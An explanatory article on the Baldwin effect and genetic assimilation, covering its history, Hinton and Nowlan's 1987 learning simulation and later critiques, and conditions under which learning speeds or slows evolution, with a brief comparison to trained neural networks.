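# The Baldwin effect and genetic assimilation: how learned behavior becomes innate, in evolution and in trained neural networks

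## What are the Baldwin effect and genetic assimilation?

The Baldwin effect is the idea in evolutionary biology that learning can steer evolution. What animals learn in their lifetimes changes which genes help them survive, and so which genes spread, even though no animal inherits what its parents learned. Genetic assimilation is the second stage, in which selection leads organisms to develop a trait without the environmental trigger it first required.

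The woodpecker finch of the Galápagos Islands may be an example of learned behavior becoming innate. It holds a twig or cactus spine in its beak and probes branches with it for grubs. Papineau, in *Social Learning and the Baldwin Effect*, asks the reader to suppose that young finches once had to learn this from their parents and other skilled birds. Today the behavior is largely innate, though each finch still needs a little trial and error during a short critical period. Learning to use a spine changes a finch's brain but not the DNA in its eggs or sperm, so its chicks don't inherit what it learned. If finches did once have to learn the skill, which is Papineau's supposition rather than an observation, something else must explain how later chicks came to hatch with most of it.

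Ordinary natural selection doesn't easily explain this either. The skill has several parts (finding a tool, trimming it if necessary, grasping it, probing in the right places), and none of them is any use alone. A gene that disposes a chick to pick up twigs helps only if the bird also comes to probe with them. If the bird can learn the rest, the gene gives it a head start. Most explanations of the effect build on this point.

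### The basic terms

An organism's genotype is its genetic makeup, and its phenotype is all its observable traits, including behavior. The phenotype depends on both genotype and environment, or p = f(g, e). Plasticity is the ability of one genotype to produce different phenotypes in different environments. Learning is the most obvious kind, and Turney's *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* also gives suntans and calluses as examples.

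If one holds the genotype fixed and varies the environment, f traces out a norm of reaction. Papineau calls a trait innate to the extent that its norm of reaction is flat, meaning that the trait develops reliably across a wide range of environments. Innateness then comes in degrees, and no trait is completely innate, since a strange enough environment can disrupt even the growth of basic organs. The Baldwin effect requires only that a trait become more innate, as when a skill that once took lessons from a parent comes to take only a little practice.

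Canalization means that development reaches the same result despite disturbance. The British biologist C. H. Waddington, who introduced the idea, pictured development as a ball rolling down a channel. The deeper the channel, the harder it is to knock the ball off course. For instance, normal hands matter so much to survival that selection should favor genotypes that produce them even under unusual conditions.

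A fitness landscape maps each genotype to its reproductive success, pictured as height over a space in which similar genotypes lie close together. Selection tends to move a population uphill. If the landscape is flat except for a single spike, the population has no slope to climb. Tool use in the finch looks like such a spike if none of its parts helps the bird reproduce until all of them are present.

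### From 1896 to 1953

For much of the nineteenth century, biologists explained how learned behavior becomes innate by saying that offspring inherit what their parents acquire. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck held this view, and Darwin accepted some inheritance of this kind alongside natural selection. The German biologist August Weismann then argued that the fertilized egg sets aside material for reproduction, and that the rest of the body contributes nothing to it. If he was right, offspring could not inherit changes to a parent's brain or muscles.

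Herbert Spencer, one of Weismann's opponents, asked how a deer's antlers could grow heavier over the generations unless the skull, neck and forelimbs all changed together. In *On Modification and Variation*, the English comparative psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan (1896) retells Weismann's answer, which relies on plasticity. Each deer's neck strengthens under the load it carries. Its fawns don't inherit the added strength, but they do inherit tissue that responds to load in the same way. A deer born with a tendency to grow heavier antlers therefore survives.

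Morgan reversed the argument, so that the acquired change came first and the hereditary one second. Two Americans, the psychologist James Mark Baldwin and the paleontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn, proposed the same idea in the same year. Morgan and Baldwin discovered the overlap when they both spoke at a meeting of the New York Academy of Sciences. Radick, in *The Baldwin Effect and the Potentialities for Thoughtful Darwinism around 1900*, attributes the coincidence partly to the fact that Lamarck's theory was losing support while everyone still understood its appeal. He also points to shared reading, since Morgan and Baldwin both knew a posthumous book by George Romanes that describes something very like the effect. Bateson (2011), in *The Impact of the Organism on Its Descendants*, gives priority to Douglas Spalding, who had described the sequence 23 years earlier in *Macmillan's Magazine*.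 In Spalding's account, animals first learn a behavior, and then those that can perform it more efficiently without learning survive better.

Baldwin called the process "organic selection", a name that has confused readers since. Griffiths, in *Beyond the Baldwin Effect*, shows that Baldwin's 1895 book had used the phrase for the way a single animal tries many movements and keeps those that work. Griffiths suspects that Baldwin redefined it to strengthen a claim to priority. After consulting Lloyd Morgan and Osborn, Baldwin published a short joint vocabulary in *Organic Selection* (1897). In it, a "modification" is a change acquired during life, a "variation" is an inborn change, and a "coincident variation" is an inborn change in the same direction as a modification.

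Mendelian genetics soon made a compromise with Lamarckism seem unnecessary. Waddington approached the subject through embryology. He wrote about canalization in 1942, and in 1953 he gave the name "genetic assimilation" to a result he had seen in fruit flies. A wing defect that was first induced by heat appeared without heat after generations of selection. In the same issue of the journal *Evolution*, the paleontologist George Gaylord Simpson coined the term "Baldwin effect" for a process with three steps that may overlap in time: individuals acquire useful changes that are not hereditary, genetic factors with similar effects occur in the population, and selection spreads those factors. Simpson thought the process was possible but probably of little importance.

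### The two phases

Later writers usually compress Simpson's steps into two phases. In the first, plasticity lets some members of a population cope with a new situation. In the second, selection favors genotypes that need less learning or other adjustment to reach the same result.

Morgan compared each heritable feature of an organism to a pendulum swinging through a small arc. While the organism fits its surroundings, any large swing is harmful, and selection damps it. If the surroundings change too fast for inborn variation to keep up, races without enough plasticity die out. In those that survive, individuals adjust during life, for example by strengthening a bone through use. The pendulum for that bone can then swing more freely in one direction, because an inborn tendency toward a stronger bone assists the adjustment, while a tendency toward a weaker one hinders it. Morgan applied this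 to the evolution of the horse's foot. A foal born with a slightly larger middle toe starts with an advantage, and use can enlarge the toe further than it could in a foal born with a smaller one. Morgan wrote that "modification would lead; variation follow in its wake." Over many generations under constant conditions, animals come to inherit what their ancestors had to acquire during life.

Bateson notes that for a long time in the middle of the process, the population contains individuals that look alike but developed differently. Some developed the trait in response to the environment, while others produced part or all of it spontaneously.

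An example in Baldwin (1896), *A New Factor in Evolution*, reveals a difficulty with the second phase. Baldwin imagines creatures that hold things with the thumb and fingers on the same side, until some discover how to grasp with the thumb opposite the fingers. This grasp is so valuable that all the young that fail to learn it die. The survivors' offspring are intelligent or imitative enough to learn it too, so Baldwin says an inborn version can be "waited for indefinitely". This is a strength of the account, because learning keeps the creatures alive in the meantime. But if every youngster learns the grasp quickly and well, being born with it confers no advantage, so selection doesn't favor it. The second phase requires learning to be slow, unreliable or otherwise disadvantageous.

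The first phase is also open to doubt. In its simplest version, learning saves a population from extinction while the right genes accumulate. Papineau calls this a "breathing space" and, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, thinks it seldom matters. An asteroid strike or the felling of a whole forest is too drastic for any new behavior to save the population. A changing climate or a new predator leaves time to learn but rarely threatens the entire population, so genetic selection would have had time to work even without learning.

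The philosopher John Watkins has raised a more general objection. Animals that survive by learning a trait are no more likely than others to carry genes that make it innate, so it is unclear why their learning should help those genes spread. Papineau replies that a gene that makes one part of a complex skill innate also makes the remaining parts easier to learn. The gene is therefore an advantage long before genes for all the parts exist, but only if the animal can learn the rest. On this view, learning matters more because it makes partial solutions useful than because it rescues the population. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan put this idea into a computer simulation in 1987.

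### How the Baldwin effect differs from its neighbors

Turney's example of a short-necked animal stretching to reach the leaves of a tall tree helps separate several ideas that people often confuse.

Under Lamarckian inheritance, the stretching itself would alter the genes that the animal passes on, and its young would have slightly longer necks as a result. This requires a mechanism that works backward from a phenotype and an environment to a genotype that would produce that phenotype. Turney considers such a mechanism biologically implausible, and hard to build even in software. In one of his projects, the "genotype" was a string of bits that set the bias of a program for building decision trees, the environment was a body of data, and the phenotype was the finished tree. Computing the tree from the bits and the data was easy, but nobody knows an algorithm that computes the bits from the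 tree and the data.

In the Baldwin effect, parents pass on their ability to stretch, not the effects of stretching, and good stretchers leave more young. Once the population lives on high leaves, a longer neck at birth can also become an advantage, and natural selection can favor it. The result resembles what Lamarck expected, so the Baldwin effect is easy to confuse with Lamarckian inheritance.

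Genetic assimilation has taken place when the young grow long necks even if they never stretch. Many authors, including Papineau, use "Baldwin effect" only for cases that end this way. The wider usage is more helpful for asking how learning affects evolution, because it doesn't assume that the learning eventually disappears. According to the evolutionary ecologist Erika Crispo, genetic assimilation reduces plasticity without changing the trait's average, whereas the Baldwin effect shifts the average and may increase plasticity.

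The biologist Mary Jane West-Eberhard's term "genetic accommodation" is broader than assimilation. It covers any genetic adjustment of an induced trait. For example, selection might make the neck stretch more readily, less readily, or with less harm to the animal. Assimilation is the case in which the trait stops depending on its trigger.

### What Baldwin meant by social heredity

Baldwin also wrote about "social heredity", his term for the way young animals learn, through imitation and instruction, what the older animals around them do. He regarded it as a true form of heredity, partly because it passes functions down the generations and partly because it affects physical heredity, by keeping alive the animals whose inborn variations suit them to such learning. It also preserves skills that "either are not yet, or never do become, congenital at all", so a species that teaches its young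 well enough might never need the instinct.

Griffiths even calls the Baldwin effect an addendum to this theory, and points out that Baldwin hardly developed it after 1897. Le, in *Organic Selection and Social Heredity*, reads Baldwin similarly, and quotes passages in which social learning breaks up human instincts to make room for plasticity, the reverse of assimilation. Le attributes the narrower modern picture largely to Simpson's version. Most later computer models are based on that version, with individuals that learn alone and a second phase in which inborn traits replace learned ones. Such models can show that assimilation is possible, but they are a poor guide to species in which the young learn easily and accurately from others.

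### The comparison with neural networks

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training sets them by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the network's error on some examples, moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. When someone uses a trained language model, the weights normally stay fixed and the model works from its context, the text currently in front of it, including instructions, examples and its own output so far. In-context learning is adaptation to a task from that text alone, as when a model sees a few words in a made-up code and goes on to encode new ones correctly. The comparison to be tested treats the weights as the inheritance and the context as the lifetime. Training is then the slow outer loop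 and in-context learning the fast inner loop, and whatever the model works out in one context is lost when the context ends, as a finch's learning is lost when it dies. Turney had already likened instinct to a strong bias in a learning program, which speeds up learning if it is correct and takes more data to overcome if it is wrong. If the comparison holds, training should tend to fix in the weights the capacities that a model would otherwise have to work out anew in each context, at least where the task stays the same. The comparison is clearly imperfect, because gradient descent calculates which way to change the weights, whereas evolution depends on suitable variations turning up, so some forms of training may be closer to Lamarck than to Baldwin.

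## How can learning that is not inherited guide evolution?

Learning can guide evolution by giving a selective advantage to genotypes that contain most of a solution but not all of it. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) demonstrated this with a model simple enough to check by hand. Its fitness landscape is flat except for a single spike, which is the worst case for ordinary selection, and its organisms learn in the crudest possible way. The model concerns a complex trait that is equally useful in every generation. Hinton and Nowlan also accept the common explanation that learning helps organisms cope with unpredictable surroundings, but their model does not depend on it.

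### The model

Every organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each connection. Each gene has three forms, or alleles. Allele 1 puts the connection in, allele 0 leaves it out, and allele ? installs a switch that the organism can open or close during its life. Only one combination of present and absent connections helps the organism reproduce. Later authors assume for convenience that this combination has all 20 connections present, so 1 is always the right allele, 0 the wrong one and ? undecided.

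The organism learns by setting all its switches at random on each trial. If the whole network is correct, it keeps those settings for life. Otherwise it guesses again, up to 1,000 times. Even when 19 of the 20 connections are correct, it gets no hint that it is close. An organism with a wrong allele can never succeed, because it has no switch at that connection.

The population has 1,000 organisms. At the start, 25% of alleles are right, 25% are wrong and 50% are undecided. An organism that succeeds on guess number g has a fitness of 1 + 19(1 − g/1000), so success on guess 500 gives 10.5, and an organism that never succeeds has a fitness of 1. An organism's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness. Each mating produces one child, which takes its genes from one parent up to a random point and from the other parent after it. An undecided allele is still undecided when the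 child inherits it, whatever setting the parent found, so nothing learned passes to the next generation. There is no mutation, so an allele that disappears from a position in the whole population can't come back.

Without switches, 20 genes with two alleles each allow 2^20 combinations, about a million, and all but one are equally useless. Hinton and Nowlan compare finding the useful one to looking for a needle in a haystack. In their comparison, learning is like having someone who only needs to tell you when you are getting close.

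### The slope that learning creates

An organism with no wrong alleles and k undecided ones has probability p = 1/2^k of setting all k switches correctly in one guess. It uses an average of (1 − (1 − p)^1000)/p guesses, counting 1,000 if it never succeeds. Each guess lowers fitness by 0.019 points, so expected fitness is 20 minus 0.019 times that average.

With five undecided genes, p is 1/32, the organism needs 32 guesses on average, and its expected fitness is 20 − 0.61 = 19.39. With ten undecided genes, there are 1,024 possible settings and only 1,000 guesses. The organism fails 38% of the time and uses 639 guesses on average, so its expected fitness is 7.87. Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, gives the expected fitness for every k from 0 to 20. The table below lists some of these values and the percentage by which fitness rises if one more undecided gene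 becomes right.

| Undecided genes (k) | Possible settings | Expected fitness | Gain from one fewer undecided gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.009 | 0.9% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1.287 | 22% |
| 13 | 8,192 | 2.113 | 49% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 3.140 | 58% |
| 11 | 2,048 | 4.965 | 58% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.868 | 48% |
| 8 | 256 | 15.233 | 15% |
| 6 | 64 | 18.784 | 3.2% |
| 5 | 32 | 19.392 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 8 | 19.848 | 0.4% |
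| 1 | 2 | 19.962 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 1 | 20.000 | |

(Strictly, an organism born with the correct network would succeed on its first guess and score 19.981. Harvey counts its success as guess zero, which gives 20.)

Without learning, every row except the last would have a fitness of 1. With learning, fitness rises as the number of undecided genes falls from 20 to zero. But this rise occurs only among genotypes without wrong alleles. An organism with five wrong alleles is no worse off than one with a single wrong allele, so selection doesn't favor removing the first four. The population has to produce a genotype without wrong alleles by chance before selection can act on these differences in fitness.

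Learning makes that luck far more likely. A random member of the starting population has no wrong alleles with probability (3/4)^20, or 0.3%, so about three organisms in 1,000 start on the slope. If all 20 alleles had to be right, the probability would be (1/4)^20, or about one in a trillion. Among the organisms with no wrong alleles, undecided alleles are twice as common as right ones, so these organisms average about 13 undecided genes. With 13 undecided genes, about one organism in nine finds the network, and expected fitness is twice that of an organism with a wrong allele.

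The same fitness values explain why selection removes wrong alleles first, even where undecided alleles take their place. Suppose an organism has five undecided genes and no wrong ones. Changing one of the five to the wrong allele would lower the organism's fitness by 18.4 points, while changing it to the right allele would raise it by only 0.3.

Selection then acts on the undecided genes, strongly at first. When the number of undecided genes, k, is between 13 and 10, each additional right gene raises expected fitness by about 50% or more. A right allele with a 48% advantage doubles its odds against the undecided one in about two generations. Doubling takes about 22 generations at k = 6 and about 360 at k = 1. Hinton and Nowlan noticed that selection weakened in this way, and explained that an organism with only a few switches left to set nearly always finds the correct settings within a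 few trials.

### A typical run

The computer scientist Richard Belew reran and analyzed the simulation, and reported in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture* (1990) that allele frequencies hardly change in the first generations. A few organisms find the correct network, but they mate mostly with organisms that carry wrong alleles, so most of their children inherit some. Eventually two successful organisms mate, and because neither carries a wrong allele, all their children can learn the network. As such children multiply, they increasingly mate with one another, and within a few generations the wrong alleles are almost gone. Right alleles also replace undecided ones, but more and more slowly. After 500 generations, about 30% of the alleles in Belew's population were still undecided.

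The timing of the takeoff varies considerably between runs because it depends on two successful organisms happening to mate. In Harvey's runs, it usually came between generations 5 and 15. When Belew raised the starting share of wrong alleles to 31%, the takeoff came after a long delay, and the run then proceeded as usual.

Belew also points out that Hinton and Nowlan chose their numbers carefully. The average organism starts with ten undecided genes, which allow 1,024 settings, and it has 1,000 guesses. From this, Belew expects about two successful organisms in the first generation. But the organisms that can succeed have about 13 undecided genes. Harvey accounts for this and gets an average of 0.56 successful organisms, with a 57% chance of none. The starting conditions are therefore harder than Belew estimated, though still easy enough for learning to work.

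### Why some genes stay undecided

In Hinton and Nowlan's graph, the share of undecided alleles levels off at about 45%. Belew got about 30%, and Harvey's 20 runs ended with between 6% and 20% after 500 generations. Belew thought that selection would eventually bring the share down to zero, though very slowly, but Harvey showed that it usually does not reach zero.

Harvey tracked the genes of the first successful organism. Within about ten generations, they typically made up half or more of all the genes in the population. The organism's undecided alleles spread along with its right ones because they were in the same genotype, an effect geneticists call hitch-hiking.

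Genetic drift, the random change in allele frequencies from one generation to the next, then removes the remaining variation. If 300 of 1,000 organisms carry an undecided allele at some position and there is no selection, the chance that exactly 300 will carry it in the next generation is only 4%. The number changes randomly until it reaches zero or 1,000, and without mutation it stays there. So when 10% of a population's alleles are undecided, every organism usually has the same two undecided genes and the right alleles for the other 18.

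Drift overwhelms selection when 2sN is well below 1, where s is the advantage of the right allele and N is the population size. Harvey also calculated that 2sN is 3.8 for the last undecided gene, so selection should usually outweigh drift. Yet he found up to four genes stuck in the undecided state, where 2sN is about 15. Hitch-hiking explains this, because it had already made the undecided allele nearly universal at those positions before the weak selection of the later generations could remove it.

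Weak selection can't explain why progress halts at 45% in the original graph. A population at that level has nine undecided genes on average, and at k = 9 one more right gene still raises expected fitness by 31%. Harvey couldn't account for the figure either, and suggested that the program had a quirk or that Hinton and Nowlan had drawn the graph by hand as a rough indication.

Le (2026), in *The forces at hand*, confirmed the role of drift in longer runs. After 2,500 generations with individual learning, 10% of genes were undecided throughout the population and the other 90% had a fixed allele of 0 or 1. Le also proved that once the wrong alleles have gone, and as long as the environment doesn't change, an additional undecided gene can never raise expected fitness, because it can only lower the chance that a guess is correct. In populations that began with 20%, 50% and 80% undecided alleles,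 the shares after 600 generations were 16%, 10% and 12%, so selection was clearly reducing them in all three cases. The undecided genes that remain at the end of a run are therefore not evidence that selection favors learning.

### Whether evolution needed the learning

Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. They explained that even if a perfect organism appeared, mating would break up its genotype, so it would leave fewer than one perfect child on average. The biologist John Maynard Smith agreed in a *Nature* commentary, *When learning guides evolution* (1987). He argued that if half of all alleles are right, a perfect organism appears about once in 1,000 generations in a population of 1,000, and its offspring lose the adaptation.

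Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, tested this claim and found it wrong. They simulated 1,000 organisms that could not learn, with equal proportions of right and wrong alleles. In 14 of 100 runs, the perfect genotype took over the whole population within 150 generations. In a larger set of simulations, it took over 17% of the time, after 174 generations on average. With about 10,000 organisms it almost always took over, and with 100,000 it did so in only 28 generations.

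The mistake was in the number of perfect children. Suppose a perfect organism mates with a random one whose genes are each right with probability q. The child takes its genes from the perfect parent up to one of 19 equally likely points and from the other parent after that, so it is perfect only if all the later genes are also right. The chance of this is (q + q² + … + q^19)/19, which is very nearly q/(1 − q) divided by 19. If q is 1/2, the chance is about 1/19. The perfect organism has a fitness of 20 and every other organism has a fitness of 1, so the perfect organism is the first parent in about 20 matings and leaves about 20/19 perfect children from them. It is also the second parent in other matings, which roughly doubles the total to two. Once a perfect organism appears, its descendants therefore tend to multiply.

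But the result depends on q. Without learning, an undecided allele is as useless as a wrong one, so only a quarter of the alleles in Hinton and Nowlan's starting population are useful. Then q/(1 − q) is 1/3 instead of 1, and the perfect organism leaves about 0.7 perfect children, counting both kinds of mating. That is below one, as Hinton and Nowlan said. With learning, a mate's gene does no harm if it is right or undecided. The probability of that is 3/4, so q/(1 − q) is 3. Although those children still have to guess some settings, mating is much less destructive when undecided genes are common and organisms can learn.

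Santos and colleagues therefore refuted the general claim that sexual populations can't solve the problem without learning, but they didn't show that learning was unnecessary in Hinton and Nowlan's starting population.

They also compared the amount of searching. In each generation, 1,000 organisms with 1,000 guesses each can make up to a million guesses. About 100,000 organisms without learning do equally well, so one additional organism is worth about ten guesses. Hinton and Nowlan had written that a guess can be almost as helpful as a whole new organism, which looks like an overestimate. But they also wrote that a guess takes much less time and energy than producing an organism. If it takes less than a tenth as much, learning is still the more efficient way to search.

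### Whether the learned behavior became innate

A second criticism concerns the other half of the Baldwin effect, in which a learned behavior becomes innate. In *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017), Fontanari and Santos, two of the three critics, argue that the original graph and its many repetitions showed only that selection favors the ability to learn. A learned behavior becomes innate only if the undecided alleles also disappear, so they ran the model until every organism had the same genotype. They repeated this between 100,000 and 100 million times for each combination of settings and counted how often that genotype was the perfect one.

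With the original settings, it won in 16.7% of runs, after an average of 2,026 generations in those runs. Without learning, and with the same starting frequencies, the estimated probability is about 9 in 100 million. That event is too rare to simulate, so the estimate comes from fitting a curve to runs in which more than 34% of alleles were right at the start and extending it down to 25%. Even if the estimate is off by a factor of a hundred, learning makes a very large difference from this starting point.

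The results of the two papers look quite different side by side. All of them are for 1,000 organisms with 20 genes.

| Population | Right alleles at the start | Runs in which the perfect genotype won | Average generations when it won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning, up to 1,000 guesses | 25% | 16.7% | 2,026 |
| No learning | 25% | about 0.00001% | too rare to measure |
| No learning | 50% | 17.2% | 174 |

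The learners were no better at making the perfect genotype universal than non-learners that started with twice as many right alleles, and they took more than ten times as long. But they were much better at reaching high fitness. In a version of the model with only 300 guesses, Le found that all 12 populations of individual learners solved the problem, with an average fitness of 19.69. Without learning, 2 of 12 populations solved it and the rest stayed at the lowest fitness, so the average was 4.16.

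Fontanari and Santos also found that learning can make the perfect genotype less likely to take over the population. This happens when the starting population has few undecided alleles and almost half of all its alleles are correct, which gives populations without learning a fair chance of success. Learning probably does harm here because an organism with one or two undecided alleles is almost as fit as a perfect one. An undecided allele can therefore spread by hitch-hiking and drift until every organism carries it, and the perfect genotype can then never take over.

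The number of guesses has a similar double effect. If organisms get very few, almost none of them learns the network, and the slope disappears. If they get very many guesses, the last few switches barely reduce fitness, and selection hardly removes them. The best number for making the perfect genotype universal is near 2^(0.4L), where L is the number of genes. For 20 genes this is 256, about a quarter of what Hinton and Nowlan allowed. With 256 guesses, an organism with one switch loses 0.15 points of fitness instead of 0.04, so selection against the last switch is about four times as strong.

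Evolution doesn't reach this best number by itself. Fontanari and Santos gave each organism an extra gene that set its maximum number of guesses, from 1 to 2,000, and selection favored high values. Their fitness rule penalizes each guess as a share of the maximum, so if two organisms both succeed on guess 100, the one with the higher maximum is fitter. A higher maximum therefore benefits the individual learner but makes its descendants less likely to be born with the complete network.

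Whether the original simulation showed learned behavior becoming innate depends partly on the standard. Fontanari and Santos require every gene to be right in every organism. Most runs fail that test, since in 19 of Harvey's 20, at least one gene had become undecided throughout the population. But Papineau defines innateness as a matter of degree, and by that definition most of the behavior did become innate. The first organisms able to learn the network had about 13 switches, with 8,192 possible settings. After 500 generations, a typical organism in Harvey's runs had two switches and needed about four guesses. The original graph is weaker evidence, because an organism with nine switches and 512 possible settings still has a great deal to learn.

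### Cooperation in place of learning

Cooperation, like learning, can make partial solutions valuable. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) replaces learning with cooperation in a similar simulation. There are 1,024 organisms with 20 genes each, and every allele is either right or wrong. The organisms form random groups of four, and a group succeeds if, for each gene, at least one member has the right allele. Organisms in groups that fail form new groups, up to 20 times, and those in groups that succeed early have more offspring.

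At the start, 30% of alleles are right, so each organism has about six right genes out of 20. A random group then has about a 0.4% chance of succeeding, so about one of the 256 groups succeeds. From there the average number of right genes rises quickly to 16 and then slowly toward 20. The rise slows for the same reason as in Hinton and Nowlan's model. When organisms average 16 right genes, a group of four already succeeds 97% of the time, so a seventeenth makes little difference. When Houghton added a reproductive advantage for organisms that had all 20 right genes themselves, the average rose quickly to 20.

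Houghton calls the model a demonstration rather than a proof. The model applies only if animals with different parts of a trait can benefit by combining them. This is more plausible for behavior than for anatomy, because four animals that each have a different quarter of an eye can't put the quarters together to see.

### Recognizing success

The organisms in Hinton and Nowlan's model must recognize the correct network when they find it, so that they can stop guessing. Hinton and Nowlan say so in a footnote, and add that this ability must exist before learning can affect evolution. They conclude that some traits that genes now specify may once have been goals that an organism's ancestors pursued. Belew finds it perhaps absurd that an animal could know when its own neural wiring is correct, but not that it could recognize a good result. A finch, for example, doesn't need to know anything about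 its brain if it can tell that it has caught a grub. Similarly, AI training that samples many answers and keeps the correct ones needs a way to tell which answers are correct.

Suppose the organisms in the model can't recognize success and keep resetting their switches at random. An organism with k undecided genes then has the correct network for only 1/2^k of its trials. If fitness still depends on the share of life spent with the correct network, it is 1 + 19/2^k. With five undecided genes this is 1.6 instead of 19.4, and with ten it is 1.02 instead of 7.9, so most of the slope disappears. But selection against the last undecided gene would be very strong, because an organism with one undecided gene would have a fitness of 10.5 and an organism with none a fitness of 20. The ability to recognize success makes the slope broad enough for a population to find, but it also weakens selection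 against the last undecided genes.

### Which landscapes leave room for the effect

The model also assumes that each connection has its own gene, so replacing a ? with a 1 is enough to make a learned setting innate. Real genomes don't work like this. Downing (2009), in *Computational Explorations of the Baldwin Effect*, points out that a human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, while the genome has only tens of thousands of genes. No gene corresponds to a particular chess opening, but Downing suggests that evolution could build in something more general, such as a good memory for sequences, by changing the chemistry of a whole brain region. Hinton and Nowlan anticipated part of this objection, arguing that learning would still help if each gene only influenced the probabilities of many connections, though they didn't simulate such a case.

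Hinton and Nowlan considered the shape of the fitness landscape the most important limit on their result. Learning helps in their model because the landscape would otherwise have no slope. If each part of a trait is useful on its own, ordinary selection can assemble the parts one by one, and the Baldwin effect is of little interest. For example, a finch that pokes clumsily with a twig and catches one grub a day may already have an advantage over one that catches none.

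It is hard to know how common isolated peaks are in nature. Fontanari and Santos think structures that are useless until complete are unlikely to exist, because complex organs evolved from simpler ones that were already useful, sometimes for a different purpose. Hinton and Nowlan argue that even if evolution's success shows that its landscapes have slopes, learning and other forms of adjustment during life may have created some of them. Their model can't show whether this happened, because they built its landscape to be flat. On a landscape that already slopes upward, learning may slow evolution by making good and bad genotypes perform alike.

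## When does learning speed evolution up, and when does it slow it down?

Learning speeds evolution up when it raises the fitness of genetically better organisms by a larger proportion than that of worse ones, and slows it down when the worse ones gain proportionally more. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, where only one network improves fitness, only organisms with nearly the right genes can learn that network, so learning strengthens selection for those genes. But if animals can make up for almost any inborn weakness by learning, good genes bring little advantage and selection for them weakens.

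### The fitness-ratio condition

Learning has sped evolution up in some simulations and slowed it down in others. *How adaptive learning affects evolution* (Sznajder, Sabelis and Egas, 2012) reviews the conflicting models and traces the disagreement to differences in how learning changes the phenotype, how phenotypes translate into fitness, and the time scale used to measure the speed of evolution.

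Paenke, Sendhoff and Kawecki (2007), in *Influence of plasticity and learning on evolution under directional selection*, found a general condition that explains several of these models and covers any kind of plasticity, even random noise in development. The version in *The Influence of Learning on Evolution*, by Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff (2009), is the easiest to use. Let f(x) be the fitness of genotype x without learning and f_l(x) its fitness with learning. The ratio g(x) = f_l(x)/f(x) is the factor by which learning multiplies that genotype's fitness. If g rises toward the optimum, the population's average genotype moves further in the next generation with learning than without it. If g falls toward the optimum, the average moves less far, and if g is constant, learning makes no difference.

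Suppose a population contains two equally common genotypes with fitnesses of 1 and 2. The better one produces two thirds of the offspring. If learning doubles both fitnesses, to 2 and 4, that share stays the same. If learning adds 1 to both, for fitnesses of 2 and 3, the better genotype's share drops to 60%. Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff (2006), in *On the Influence of Lifetime Learning on Selection Pressure*, point out that a constant loss has the opposite effect. If learning only lowers both fitnesses by 0.5, to 0.5 and 1.5, the better genotype's share rises to 75%.

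The ratio matters because f_l is f multiplied by g. Learning therefore acts like a second round of selection, in which each genotype survives in proportion to g. If g is higher for better genotypes, both rounds favor the same genotypes.

The result is exact for a single generation if organisms reproduce in proportion to their fitness, the whole population is on one slope, and g either rises or falls across its entire range. Over many generations it is approximate, because learners and non-learners end up on different parts of the slope.

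Useful learning therefore can't speed evolution all the way to an optimum. An organism born at the optimum has nothing to gain from learning, so g is at most 1 there. If learning is useful at any other point, g is above 1 at that point and must decrease somewhere between it and the optimum.

### A smooth peak and the hiding effect

The simplest case in which learning slows evolution is a fitness peak shaped like a bell curve, f(x) = exp(−x²/2σ²), where x is the distance between the inborn trait and the optimum, and σ is the width of the peak. Biologists measure the strength of selection by the selection gradient, f′/f, which is the proportional change in fitness for a small change in genotype. Here it equals −x/σ², so selection is stronger the further a population is from the optimum.

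If every organism learns its way across half the distance to the optimum, an organism born at x ends up at x/2. Its fitness is then exp(−x²/8σ²), and the gradient is −x/4σ², a quarter of its former value. Selection on the finished trait is half as strong at half the distance, and moving the genotype by one unit now moves the finished trait by only half a unit, which halves the gradient again.

| Distance from the optimum at birth | Fitness without learning | Fitness with learning | Ratio |
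|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 0.135 | 0.607 | 4.48 |
| 1σ | 0.607 | 0.882 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

Without learning, an organism born 1σ from the optimum leaves about 4.5 times as many young as one born 2σ away, but with learning it leaves only 1.45 times as many. If the population's genetic variance stays at 1% of σ², its average genotype takes about 70 generations to get halfway to the optimum without learning and about 280 with it. More effective learning slows evolution even more. If learning covers 90% of the distance, the gradient drops to 1% of its original value.

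Throughout, the learners are still fitter than non-learners with the same genes. At a distance of 2σ they are 4.5 times as fit, so slow genetic change is not evidence that learning harms them.

In 1997, Giles Mayley coined the term "hiding effect" for the way learning hides genetic differences from selection. Lambert, in *Baldwin Effect*, quotes the biologist Ernst Mayr making the same argument in 1970, that selection may weaken when individuals can adjust to their conditions without genetic change.

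Daniel Papaj's 1994 model of insects shows how strongly learning can hide innate differences from selection. The insects must adapt to a new environment with only one species of host plant. Each insect's response to the plant is a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is best, and every learning trial closes the same fraction of the remaining gap between the response and 1. Fitness is 1 minus the square of the average gap over the insect's life. In the example Paenke and colleagues use (100 trials, each closing about 6% of the gap), the average gap over a lifetime is about a sixth of the gap at birth. Without learning, an insect born with a response of 0.8 has a fitness of 0.96 and one born at 0.2 has a fitness of 0.36, so the better insect leaves 2.7 times as many young. With learning, it leaves less than 2% more. Paenke and colleagues prove that in this model, the ratio of fitness with learning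 to fitness without it falls as the innate response approaches the optimum, whatever the speed of learning and the number of trials.

### Costs and learning curves

In the bell-curve example, learning has no drawbacks. Mayley (1996) notes in *No Pain, No Gain* that the ability to adapt during life may have drawbacks as well as benefits. Their effect on the speed of evolution depends on whether some organisms lose more fitness than others. If maintaining a larger brain cuts every organism's fitness by 10%, the ratio falls by the same factor everywhere and the speed doesn't change. If organisms with more to learn lose more fitness, the difference restores some of the selection that learning removes.

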